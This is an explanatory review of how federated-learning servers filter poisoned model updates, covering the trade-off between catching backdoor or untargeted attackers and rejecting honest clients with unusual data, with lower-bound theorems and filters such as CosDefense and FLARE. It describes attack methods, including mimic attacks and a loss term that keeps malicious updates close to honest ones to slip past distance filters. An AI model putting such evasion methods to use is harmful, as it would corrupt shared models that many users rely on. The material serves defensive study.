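# The trade-off between detection and accuracy in defences against poisoned model updates

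## How a server filters model updates, and the two errors it can make

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The server averages these model updates into a shared model. Google uses federated learning for word prediction in its phone keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to rate the credit of small firms, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences.

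Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check what a client trained on. A client that wants to damage the model, or plant a hidden behaviour in it, can send a poisoned update. The usual protection is a filter that keeps suspicious updates out of the average. Filters let some malicious updates through and reject some honest ones, often because the honest ones come from clients with unusual data. Rejecting honest updates can make the shared model less accurate. Researchers disagree about how far a server can reduce one error without increasing the other.

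### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In the template from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the server selects some clients and sends them the current weights. Each client trains briefly on its own data and uploads the change in the weights. The server averages these changes, often counting larger datasets more heavily, and adds the result to the shared model. When the clients are phones, 50 to 5,000 devices typically take part in each round, and a model needs about 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations, there may be only two to a hundred in total, so rejecting one matters more.

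A filter sits between the upload and the average. If w is the shared model, δᵢ the update from client i, and B the set of clients that the filter accepts, the new model is

w_new = w + (1/|B|) · Σ δᵢ, summed over the clients in B.

Hard filtering, as in this formula, leaves an update out altogether. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* that the damage to a linear model depends on how far the attackers distort their updates and on their share of the averaging weight. The server cannot control the distortion, but it can cut the attackers' share to zero by excluding them. Most defences against poisoned updates try to do this, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025).

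### What attackers want, and how to measure it

An untargeted attack aims to make the shared model worse in general. A crude version flips the sign of every number in an honest update, which pushes the model away from what it should learn. This lowers main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, so an operator who tracks that figure will usually notice. NIST says these attacks tend to require control of a large percentage of the clients.

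Backdoor attacks are harder to notice because the model behaves normally on most inputs. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small sticker on a stop sign, and trains the model to give a chosen wrong answer, such as a speed limit, only when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

Measuring accuracy alone can fail to reveal a backdoor. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier on a 100-category dataset with 20 clients, four of them malicious. With no defence, the model reached 53.3% main-task accuracy, and six backdoor attacks succeeded on an average of 99.3% of triggered images. When the researchers removed the four known attackers by hand, the success rate fell to 0.3%. Accuracy also fell slightly,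 to 52.7%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the backdoored model by a small margin.

Honest clients complicate filtering because their data differ. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). In one test, Li and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by label and distributed them so that most clients held only two digits. If a client holds only 0s and 1s, local training makes its copy of the model more likely to answer 0 or 1 and less likely to answer anything else, because no other answer is ever right on its data. A client with only 7s and 8s trains its copy to favour those digits instead, so the two updates partly cancel even though both clients followed the rules.

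Many experiments use a less extreme split than two digits per client, drawing each client's mix of labels at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter α make the mixes more uneven. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5, and Kim and colleagues used 0.1 in their main test. Data can also be uneven without being split artificially. FEMNIST, a common test set of handwriting, has a separate client for each writer, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely those writers differ in style and amount of data.

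### A score and a threshold

Most filters compute a suspicion score for each update and reject every update whose score exceeds a threshold. They differ mainly in the score, which may be based on the distances between updates, their directions, or how a client's model behaves when the server probes it.

Li and colleagues score an update by compressing it with a neural network, rebuilding it, and measuring the error. The network was trained on updates from ordinary centralised training, so it rebuilds normal updates well and unusual ones badly. The threshold is the mean error of the current round. Kim and colleagues instead probe each client's model. The server holds ten clean images, runs twelve training steps in reverse to make the model perform worse on them, and measures the decline. It then compares each client's decline with the median for the round. The threshold is the level that only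 2% of scores exceeded in earlier runs without attackers.

The filter is a classifier, and two rates describe its performance. The true-positive rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of malicious updates it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of honest updates it rejects. Kim and colleagues' filter rejected 95.2% of malicious updates and 1.65% of honest ones.

If the scores stay fixed, lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. The filter still rejects every update it rejected before, plus any whose scores lie between the new and old thresholds. The number of malicious updates rejected can therefore only rise or stay the same, as can the number of honest ones. Because the totals of malicious and honest clients have not changed, the same is true of both rejection rates. This holds for any data, attack or kind of score.

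To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 80 honest and 20 malicious clients upload updates. Their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for honest clients and 2 for malicious ones. The table gives the expected number of rejections at four thresholds. Its last column repeats the calculation with a standard deviation of 2 for the honest scores.

| Reject scores above | Malicious rejected (of 20) | Honest rejected (of 80) | Honest rejected, standard deviation 2 |
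|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| 0 | 19.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

With the narrower spread, rejecting updates that score above 1 catches about 17 attackers and loses about 13 honest updates. Lowering the threshold to 0 catches not quite three more attackers and loses another 27 honest updates, around ten for each additional attacker. The lower threshold loses so many more because few honest clients score above 1, while 0 is in the middle of the honest group.

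An operator may accept this trade-off because a few missed attackers can be enough to keep a backdoor working. Kim and colleagues compared three versions of their score, each calibrated to the same false-positive rate. With the version that caught 42% of malicious updates, the backdoor worked on 82% of triggered images. With the version that caught 84%, the same rate as the threshold of 1 in the example, it still worked on 29%. The version that caught 94% brought this below 1%. An operator who already catches 84% of malicious updates may therefore have good reason to try to catch more.

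Setting the threshold automatically does not avoid the problem. The mean score in the example is 0.4, so a rule that rejects every update scoring above the round's mean would reject about 19 attackers and 28 honest clients. The rule works well against crude attackers, whose very high scores pull the mean up and away from the honest group's scores, and Li and colleagues found a large gap between the two groups in their tests. But in a round with no attackers, the rule still rejects some honest updates unless every score is identical.

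A stricter threshold cannot lower either rate, but it can reject more honest clients without catching any more attackers. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which presents a defence against clients that train on deliberately wrong labels, reports a small effect of this kind. With 40% of clients malicious, the filter caught every attacker at every setting tried. With none malicious, only the most aggressive settings made a difference, raising the false-positive rate to 9% in a single run. *FedSurrogate* (2026) reports a larger effect for its own defence, where loosening the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the false-positive rate by 76% while the true-positive rate stayed at its observed maximum.

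The argument has two limits. It compares thresholds on one score, so it doesn't apply when the server switches to a score that ranks the clients differently. It also covers only a single round, but the updates the filter accepts in one round change the shared model, which changes the updates and scores in the next.

### What heterogeneous data do to the scores

When honest clients have different data, they send different updates and their scores spread out (last column of the table). At a threshold of 1, the server then rejects 25 honest updates, up from 13. Loosening the threshold to 2 brings that number back to 13, but the server then catches only 10 attackers, down from 17.

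In the top row, an update scoring above 3 is almost certainly malicious when honest scores are narrowly spread. When they are widely spread, about five honest updates and three malicious ones score that high, so most of the updates that look worst come from honest clients. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because some honest clients score higher than nearly all the attackers.

Real scores need not follow normal curves, and uneven data will probably add a long tail of a few very unusual clients rather than widen the curves evenly. The example also favours the server by keeping the malicious scores fixed while the honest scores spread out. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a defence for uneven data, argues that attackers can exploit the differences among honest updates, making malicious updates increasingly hard to tell from honest ones. In the example, the attackers would move their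 mean score from 2 towards 0, so that their scores fall within the honest range.

### How a lost honest update costs accuracy

If the filter rejects honest clients at random, the average rests on fewer updates and gets noisier. When each honest update is the right direction plus independent noise, the noise in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates. Going from 80 honest updates to 67 raises the noise by about 9%, and going from 80 to 40 raises it by about 41%. The harm is mild because the errors point in different directions from round to round and largely cancel. The server can also use smaller steps or train for longer.

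However, filters do not drop honest clients at random. Suppose six of the 80 honest clients hold all the examples of a rare class. Dropping 13 honest clients at random would remove about one of the six, but a filter that scores clients by how unusual they look may well drop all six, and do so again in the next round. The average then contains nothing to teach the model the rare class, and it leans towards what the remaining clients have in common.

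More rounds do not correct this. Suppose the model is a single number, and each client's loss is the squared distance between that number and a value set by the client's data. Of 100 honest clients, 90 have the value 0 and ten have the value 1, so the average loss is lowest at 0.1. If the filter drops ten clients at random each round, the model fluctuates around 0.1 and settles there as the steps get smaller. If it drops the ten clients with the value 1 every round, only clients with the value 0 remain, so the model goes to 0 and stays there however long training lasts.

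Work on client selection, which mostly has nothing to do with attackers, treats the same two effects in general form. *Adaptive Determinantal Client Scheduling in Federated Learning* (2026) splits the effect of choosing only some clients into a random deviation that averages to zero and a bias that does not. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, proved how each behaves over time. After T training steps, the expected gap between the model's loss and the best achievable loss is at most

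A/(T + γ) + (8LΓ/3μ) · (ρ̃/ρ̄ − 1).

The first term shrinks as the number of steps, T, grows. It contains A, which includes the sampling noise divided by the number of clients in each round, so this noise also shrinks with more clients. The second term does not depend on T, so more steps do not reduce it. Γ measures heterogeneity as the gap between the lowest loss that one shared model can reach and the average of the lowest losses that the clients could each reach alone. The ratio ρ̃/ρ̄ reflects how skewed the selection is, and it equals 1 when selection is unbiased. L, μ and γ are constants that describe the shape of the loss. The second term disappears if the clients' data are homogeneous or selection is unbiased, but a filter working on heterogeneous data may meet neither condition.

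The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. It also gives only an upper bound, which allows for a lasting error without proving that one occurs, though the one-number model shows that one can. Cho and colleagues favoured clients on whose data the model did badly, rather than filtering updates, and training sped up by as much as three times. A filter that rejects unusual clients probably skews selection the other way, which would make training slower as well as biased.

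The same bias can arise without any filter, because some phones are available for training far more often than others. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard averaging can then miss the right solution, however many rounds it runs. The paper proposes estimating how often each client takes part and correcting for it. This correction is hard to apply to filtering, because a client that the filter always rejects has no accepted update to correct, and giving extra weight to clients that rarely pass would also give extra weight to any attacker who slipped through.

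Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit classifier with 20 clients and no attackers, on data in which each class was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy whether the clients held similar or different mixes of data. Three well-known robust rules came within about a point of that when the mixes were similar. When the mixes differed, Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6%, and the median of each weight taken separately to 80.4%. At those levels the model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

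Larger training batches did not help, because they reduce the noise within each client's update, and the problem here was the differences between clients. The size of the drop should not be generalised to other systems, because all three rules are harsher than a typical threshold filter and the imbalance was deliberately steep. The drop arose through the mechanism described above, with no attacker involved.

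The experiment also shows how much overall accuracy can hide, since it was still between 80 and 90% after most of the digits had gone missing. If a class makes up 1% of the test images, losing it entirely lowers main-task accuracy by at most one point. Filters are usually judged by this measure, which may therefore barely reflect the losses of the clients a strict filter harms most.

Researchers disagree about how much of this loss a server has to accept. Some think the trade-off is inherent, because an honest client with unusual data can send exactly the update that an attacker would send. Others attribute the loss to the signals servers use, and expect that a better score, or several scores combined, would distinguish attackers from unusual honest clients and remove most of the loss. Still others would have the server shrink a doubtful update or mix it with others instead of discarding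 it.

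## The view that the conflict is inherent: an unusual honest client can look exactly like an attacker

An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with data that nobody else holds. The server should ignore the attacker's update but use the honest one, which carries information the other clients cannot supply. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the server cannot tell which it has received. It sees only the update, and an attacker can send exactly what an unusual honest client would have sent.

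Many later papers start from the same premise. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which presents another filter, notes that a server can verify neither the origin nor the correctness of an update. For Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, the field's basic difficulty is that attackers look the same as honest clients with outlying losses.

### Ten clients and two right answers

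Suppose ten clients each send one number to a server, which must average the numbers from the honest clients. Eight clients send 0 and two send 5. The correct average is 0 if those two are malicious and 1 if they are honest.

The ten messages are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the messages must give the same answer in both. An answer of 0 is wrong by 1 if the two clients are honest, and an answer of 1 is wrong by 1 if they are malicious. An answer of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and no answer has a smaller worst-case error, because the distances from any number to 0 and to 1 add up to at least 1. Picking an answer at random doesn't help, since the expected distances also add up to at least 1.

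Suppose a filter rejects each of the two clients with probability p. Then p is its true-positive rate if the clients are malicious, and the rate at which it rejects unusual honest clients if they are honest. The filter therefore catches attackers who perfectly imitate an unusual client exactly as often as it rejects the client they imitate. If the two clients are honest, the overall false-positive rate is lower than p because the eight ordinary clients pass, and it is 20% when p = 1.

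More generally, let a fraction δ of the clients send D and the rest send 0. The two possible averages are 0 and δD, so every rule is wrong by at least δD/2 in one of the cases. If D could be anything, so could the error, and a useful result has to limit how much honest clients may disagree. When all the clients are honest, the variance of their messages is V = δ(1 − δ)D². Written in terms of V, the squared error is at least

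δV / (4(1 − δ)).

In the ten-client example, the variance among honest clients, V, is 4, which gives a minimum squared error of 0.25, the square of 0.5. When the share of possible attackers, δ, is small, the minimum squared error is roughly proportional to both δ and V.

### The lower bound for training

Karimireddy and colleagues proved the corresponding result for training a model. Let fᵢ(x) be client i's loss when the model's weights are x, let f be the average loss of the honest clients, and let f* be the lowest value f can take. The gradient ∇fᵢ(x) is the slope of the loss, which tells the client how to change the weights. At every x, the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average must be at most ζ² on average. The theorem then states that for any optimisation algorithm ALG there are n loss functions, at least (1 − δ)n of them belonging to honest clients,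 that respect this limit and for which

E[f(ALG(f₁, …, fₙ)) − f*] ≥ Ω(δζ²/μ) and E‖∇f(ALG(f₁, …, fₙ))‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²).

E denotes an average over any random choices the algorithm makes, and Ω(…) means at least some fixed positive multiple of the quantity in brackets. The honest losses are 1-smooth and μ-strongly convex, which means each is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point and curvature between μ and 1.

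The proof is the ten-client example in another form. In the first case, all the clients are honest. A fraction δ of them have the loss μx²/2 − ζx/√δ and the rest have μx²/2, so the average loss is lowest at x = ζ√δ/μ. In the second case, the fraction δ are attackers who behave as if they had the same losses as before, and the honest clients' loss is lowest at x = 0. With μ = 1, δ = 0.2 and ζ² = 5, two of the ten clients have losses that are lowest at 5, or pretend to, and the other eight have losses that are lowest at 0. The right answer is 1 if the two are honest and 0 if they are attackers.

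The algorithm receives the same information in both cases, so its excess loss is at least δζ²/(8μ) in one of them, or 0.125 with these numbers. (The paper prints 1/4 instead of 1/8, having dropped the half in the loss, but this does not affect the order of the bound.)

Running the training for longer doesn't remove the error. At a model x, an honest client whose loss is lowest at 5 sends the gradient x − 5. An attacker can send the same number in every round, so the two can look identical even after a thousand rounds. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the total error into an optimisation error and a "Byzantine error", and more computation can shrink only the first towards zero. Byzantine is the standard term for a participant who may send anything.

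Giving each client more data doesn't help either. A client with more examples can estimate its loss more precisely, but the unusual clients' losses still differ from the rest. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) proved a bound that does not depend on the number of examples per client. They point out that, in the worst case, a client may hold many identical copies of one example. Recruiting more clients also leaves the bound unchanged if the share of attackers stays the same.

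### Dissimilarity and the breakdown point

In some very simple problems, no fixed limit ζ² on disagreement holds for every setting of the weights. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) give the example of two clients who fit a straight line through the origin by least squares. One has the data point (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). If θ is the slope of the line, their gradients are θ and 0, and the variance between them is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from 0.

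Allouah and colleagues therefore use a condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets disagreement grow with the gradient itself. If H is the set of honest clients, Lᵢ is client i's loss and L_H is the average honest loss, the condition is

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖², summed over the clients in H, for every θ.

At the best shared model the average gradient is zero, so the bound reduces to G². G therefore limits how much honest clients' gradients can differ at that point, and B limits how much more they can differ when the model is far from it. The straight-line example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1. Setting B = 0 recovers the fixed limit.

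Under this condition, and with G above zero, Allouah and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if the attackers' share δ satisfies

δ < 1/(2 + B²).

This limit is the breakdown point. Below it, the excess loss that an algorithm can guarantee is still at least

(G²/8μ) · δ/(1 − (2 + B²)δ).

Earlier theory put the breakdown point at one half, where there are as many attackers as honest clients. The table shows how B lowers this point, and the error when 20% of clients are malicious.

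| B² | Breakdown point | Minimum guaranteed excess loss with 20% attackers, as a multiple of G²/μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 20% | no limit |

Attackers can succeed with far fewer than half the clients because most clients' losses may barely depend on the model. The proof uses one group of clients whose losses are lowest at a distant point z, an equally large group whose losses are lowest at 0, and a remaining majority whose losses are also lowest at 0 but nearly flat. Either of the two equal groups could be the attackers. The best model is close to z if the group at 0 is malicious, since the nearly flat losses have little effect, and at 0 if the group at z is malicious. B limits how flat the majority's losses can be compared with the others, and G limits how far away z can be. At or above the breakdown point, these limits allow z to be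 arbitrarily far away, so the error is unbounded.

Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers who reversed the sign of their updates. They tested four well-known robust rules, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages every update with those closest to it. All four failed to converge when there were four or more attackers, which is when attackers exceeded a quarter of all clients. The theorem would predict failure at a quarter if B² were 2. The result is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that every other rule would have failed at the same point.

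### The price of guarding against absent attackers

A server usually doesn't know how many attackers there are, so it has to choose how many to guard against. Suppose it guards against two among ten clients. Under the common definition, a rule is robust if, for every group of eight clients, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most κ times the group's variance. The definition covers every group of eight because any of them might be the honest clients. A smaller κ means a more accurate rule.

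Under this definition, the rule must ignore the two unusual clients among the ten above. The eight clients who sent 0 are one possible honest group, and since their variance is zero, the rule must return exactly 0. If all ten clients were in fact honest, the right answer was 1 and the variance was 4, so the squared error is 1, a quarter of the variance, even with no attacker present.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved the general version. If a share δ of the clients is malicious and the server guards against a larger share s, the best κ that any rule can guarantee is at least

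s/(1 − δ − s).

With no attackers, the minimum is 0.11 when guarding against 10% of clients and 0.67 when guarding against 40%. Guarding against too few clients is worse. The trimmed mean, a standard rule, deletes a set number of the largest and smallest values of each weight and averages the rest. If there is one more attacker than the rule allows for, one extreme value can survive the trimming and move the average by any amount.

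This result is close to the trade-off between detection and accuracy, because protection adds error to the combined update whether or not anyone attacks. However, it concerns that error and not the number of clients rejected, and Chen and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks. The rule they constructed to show that the bound has the right form may also have a κ up to 84 times the minimum, so the formula is a better guide to how the added error grows than to how large it is.

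Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, tracked the error through a whole training run and found that the squared gradient settles at a level of order κG²/(1 − κB²) instead of falling to zero. When clients estimate their gradients from small random batches, the noise adds a further permanent error. Clients can remove this added error with momentum, that is, by sending a running average of their recent gradients, but momentum does not change the error caused by differences in their data.

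Their experiments with 17 honest clients and no attackers show the difference. When the clients had nearly the same mix of digits but trained on one image at a time, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, and adding momentum brought them close to it. When the clients had very different mixes and used batches of 64, the rules also did worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum made almost no difference.

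These results differ in how widely they apply. The theorems of Karimireddy et al. and Allouah et al. cover even the best possible algorithm. The bound of Shi et al. also includes the quality of the server's rule, and they point out that it concerns the worst rule that meets the definition. Ruan et al. likewise proved their bound by constructing an unfavourable rule. So nobody can guarantee a smaller error from κ alone, but a particular filter with the same κ may do better.

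Xiang and colleagues also required that the published models not reveal whether any one client took part, which the server achieves by adding random noise. The error due to attackers is still proportional to δG²/μ², and the noise adds a second error that grows with the number of weights and falls with the square of the number of honest clients. Attackers increase this second error too, but by a factor below 1.5 in the bound as long as they are a minority.

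### What the bounds do not cover

These theorems limit how good the learned model can be in the worst case. That quality depends on which honest clients a filter rejects as well as on how many, so none of the theorems sets a minimum false-positive rate for a real filter.

A worst-case analysis also counts both explanations of a strange update equally, however unlikely one of them is. Suppose the operator in the ten-client example has good reason to put the chance that the two clients are malicious at only 1%. Answering 0.99 then gives an expected squared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the safest worst-case answer. But the operator will be badly wrong if the two are attackers, and the 1% estimate has to be based on something other than the updates.

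Attackers who want to be indistinguishable from honest clients can only send updates that an honest client could have sent. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the purest version of this, a "mimic" attack in which every attacker copies the update of the same honest client. No filter can tell the copies from the original by their content. With 20 honest clients and five attackers, the test accuracies on handwritten digits were as follows.

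| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Median of each weight | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

Plain averaging, which has no protection, was hardly affected. Copying an honest client five times gives that client too much weight, but its honest update still helps train the model. The three robust rules caused the damage by favouring the copied client and neglecting the others. Another rule, which limits how far each update can pull the average, reached 91.5%. So an attack that no filter can detect may do most of its harm through the server's own defence.

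A backdoor attacker, by contrast, cannot copy an honest update, because that would plant no backdoor. The attacker has to send an update that changes the model's response to the trigger, and this may leave a trace. Kim and colleagues' filter performed strongly against backdoors, which is consistent with the lower bounds because the attackers in those tests were not sending what an honest client would have sent. Karimireddy and colleagues left backdoors out of their analysis, noting that such attacks can exploit rare kinds of data and that defending against them was an open problem. The impossibility results are therefore much more informative about untargeted attacks than about backdoors.

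The bounds shrink to zero as the permitted disagreement between honest clients does. If G is zero and each honest client has only one best model, all honest clients share that model, and Xiang and colleagues observe that attackers then cannot deviate without standing out. The bounds depend on how much disagreement the server has to allow for, which may be more than actually exists. In the second case of Karimireddy and colleagues' proof, the honest clients agree perfectly, but the server still cannot safely reject the others because it cannot rule out that the clients had different data.

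### Models flexible enough to fit every client

Karimireddy and colleagues describe a way to avoid their own bound. The conflict in the ten-client example is permanent because a single number cannot equal both 0 and 5, but a large neural network can often fit every client's data even when the data differ. For example, one network can classify all ten digits correctly even if each client holds only two of them. Once the network fits every client's data, training on any one client's data barely changes it.

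In the terms used above, G is zero and only B is left:

E‖∇fⱼ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ B²‖∇f(x)‖², averaged over the honest clients j.

At the best shared model, the right-hand side is zero, so every honest client's gradient is also zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach a point where the gradient of the honest clients' loss is zero, despite attackers. As the model improves, honest updates shrink and become more alike, so an attacker who keeps trying to move the model becomes conspicuous. The server needs a rule whose error shrinks with the differences between honest updates. A fixed threshold set for the large differences at the start of training would not do this.

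The proof requires B² to be below 1/(60cδ), where c measures the quality of the server's rule. With 20% attackers and c = 1, B² must be below about 0.08. Much of this strictness seems to come from the method of proof, since the breakdown point for 20% attackers rules out guarantees only once B² reaches 3. Assuming a smaller B and allowing some disagreement at the best model can also meet the requirement, but then the permanent error returns.

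It is less clear how often real systems satisfy the condition. Karimireddy and colleagues think it typically holds in realistic settings, because modern networks have so many weights. But no network can fit two clients who give different answers to the same input, such as two phone users who type different words after the same phrase. The network must also train long enough to fit the rarest data, which it can't do if a filter keeps rejecting the clients who hold those data. In Ruan and colleagues' tests without attackers, a small neural network trained on very uneven data did worse with robust rules than with plain averaging, though the gap might eventually have closed with longer training.

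Flexibility also gives less protection against backdoors. A network that can fit every honest client may be able to fit the attacker's triggered examples too. If honest clients have no triggered inputs, a backdoored model can have the same honest loss as a clean one, and the theorem measures only honest loss.

### Which extra information helps

The lower bounds assume that the server has no information except what the clients send. This assumption may not hold if the server already has data it trusts. In the ten-client example, a representative sample with an average near 1 would be strong evidence that the two unusual clients are honest. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives the server a trusted dataset and proves that the remaining error is bounded even under strong attacks. The method needs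 only two honest participants, the server and one client, so it can work when most clients are attackers, which is impossible for a server without such data.

However, the trusted data have to cover the unusual cases. If a kind of example makes up 1% of honest data, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. A server that judges clients by such a sample may penalise them for having rare data. Chen and colleagues add that representative samples may resemble the clients' own records, which raises the privacy problem that federated learning is meant to avoid.

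How the server uses its data also matters. Gaucher and colleagues designed a method in which the server holds an auxiliary loss that approximates the honest clients' average loss. The method speeds up training considerably but does not lower the minimum error. The auxiliary loss approximates the curvature of the honest clients' loss, and the two cases in Karimireddy and colleagues' proof have the same curvature. They differ only in where the loss is lowest, which the server still has to learn from the clients.

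A client's history is of limited help in detecting attackers. Averaging over many rounds reduces random noise, so it exposes attackers who hide small, steady distortions in that noise. It does not expose an attacker who consistently imitates one unusual client, because the honest client's record would look the same. Gaucher and colleagues found that when clients send exact gradients, ordinary gradient descent can reach the lowest possible error, up to a constant factor, without tracking which client sent which gradient. The server needs to know the clients' identities only when their gradients are noisy. History would provide new evidence if the server knew that a client had been honest in the past and its updates then changed abruptly. The proofs exclude this case because the set of attackers is fixed throughout.

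A new way of scoring updates gives the server no new information. The server calculates distances, angles and a model's internal activations from the weights that the client sent, so two clients who send identical weights get identical scores on every measure. A better score can help only when attackers' updates differ from those of unusual honest clients and the existing score does not reflect the difference.

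## The view that better signals can separate attackers from unusual clients

Most attackers want something that honest training doesn't produce, so their updates have to differ from honest ones. Many researchers therefore blame false positives on crude measures that miss the difference, and expect defences with better measures to reject fewer honest clients.

*FedSurrogate* suggests the gain from better signals can be large. On uneven data, it rejected fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31–32% for the nearest defence that stopped backdoors about as well. It compares clients on critical layers of the network instead of the whole model, then rechecks suspects to readmit honest ones.

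### Distance and direction

Most filters compare updates as long lists of numbers. If x and y are two such lists, the usual measures are

Euclidean distance: ‖x − y‖ = √(Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ)²)

cosine similarity: cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

Here ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products xⱼyⱼ, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

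Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker can multiply an update by ten to outweigh the honest ones in the average without changing its cosine similarity to any other update. Euclidean distance does depend on length, but this can lead a filter to reject honest clients. Suppose the typical update is (1, 0), an honest client that trained for longer sends (3, 0), and an attacker sends (0, 1). The honest client is at distance 2 from the typical update and the attacker is at 1.4, so a distance filter rejects the honest client first. Their cosine similarities to the typical update are 1 and 0, so switching to that measure corrects the order here without any new information about either client.

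Both measures also treat every weight alike. If one weight matters only when a backdoor trigger is present, changing it by 0.1 moves the model exactly as far as changing any other weight by 0.1. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *FLARE*, argue that two models with nearly the same weights can therefore behave very differently. Attackers already exploit this. One attack they test trains the malicious model to minimise

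L(backdoor data) + λ · L(clean data) + ρ · ‖δ_mal − δ_ben‖,

where L is the loss, δ_mal is the malicious update, δ_ben is the average honest update, and λ and ρ set the importance of each goal. The last term keeps the malicious update close to the honest ones. They also cite an earlier attack whose malicious models were as close to honest models as those were to each other, or closer. Against such an attack, a distance threshold strict enough to catch the attacker also rejects honest clients, even though the attacker's model misbehaves and theirs do not.

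### Last-layer weights and the mix of labels

A server can apply the same measures to a more informative part of the network. In *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) had ten clients train separate digit classifiers on uneven data for 1,000 steps. The layers near the input stayed fairly similar across clients, and the last layer differed most.

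The mathematics of classification explains why. The last layer has a list of weights ωₖ for each class k. It multiplies these by the activations r of the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the output, and turns the results into a probability qₖ for each class. For an example with label y, the gradient of the standard loss with respect to ωₖ is

(qₖ − 1[y = k]) · r,

where 1[y = k] is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. Training moves the weights against the gradient. If a client has no 0s, the bracket for class 0 is positive on every example, so each step makes the model less likely to answer 0. The last-layer update is therefore a rough record of the labels a client trained on.

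This helps to expose an attacker who trains on false labels, but it also exposes honest clients who hold few classes. A client that relabels all its 0s as 8s and a client that has no 0s both make the model less likely to answer 0. Their updates differ only in degree. The attacker's update lowers the probability of 0 more strongly because q₀, the probability the model assigns to 0, is close to 1 on the relabelled images.

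Yaldiz and colleagues built a filter called CosDefense on this layer. For each client, the server computes the absolute cosine similarity between the shared model's last-layer weights and the client's last-layer update. It rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect who passes, and accepts only clients whose scores are below the mean. They expect honest updates to tend towards right angles with the current weights as training proceeds, and an attack that stops the model from learning to produce updates aligned with those weights.

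In the main test of CosDefense, the server drew ten of 100 clients each round, and 30% of the clients began an untargeted attack at round 200. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy with CosDefense was 83.4% on handwritten digits, 67.6% on images of clothing and 52.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 19–21% with a median rule that also capped the length of each update, and no better than guessing with Krum.

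This is strong evidence that CosDefense beats those two rules against that attack, but weaker evidence that the last layer is a useful signal, because the rules also differ in how they combine updates and the comparison does not include the same filter applied to all layers. Yaldiz and colleagues report accuracy but not the share of honest clients rejected. With a mean threshold, CosDefense rejects at least one client in ten even when all ten are honest.

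### Comparing activations on the same inputs

The server can also run each client's model on some inputs and compare the activations. A change in the weights then counts only to the extent that it changes those activations. FLARE does this with ten clean images from one class, which the server holds. It records the penultimate-layer activations of each client's model, which are 128 numbers for each image.

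Wang and colleagues compare two clients' sets of activations, Rᵢ and Rⱼ, by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. For m inputs, its usual estimate is

MMD(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) = [1/(m(m − 1))] · Σ k(a, a′) + [1/(m(m − 1))] · Σ k(b, b′) − (2/m²) · Σ k(a, b).

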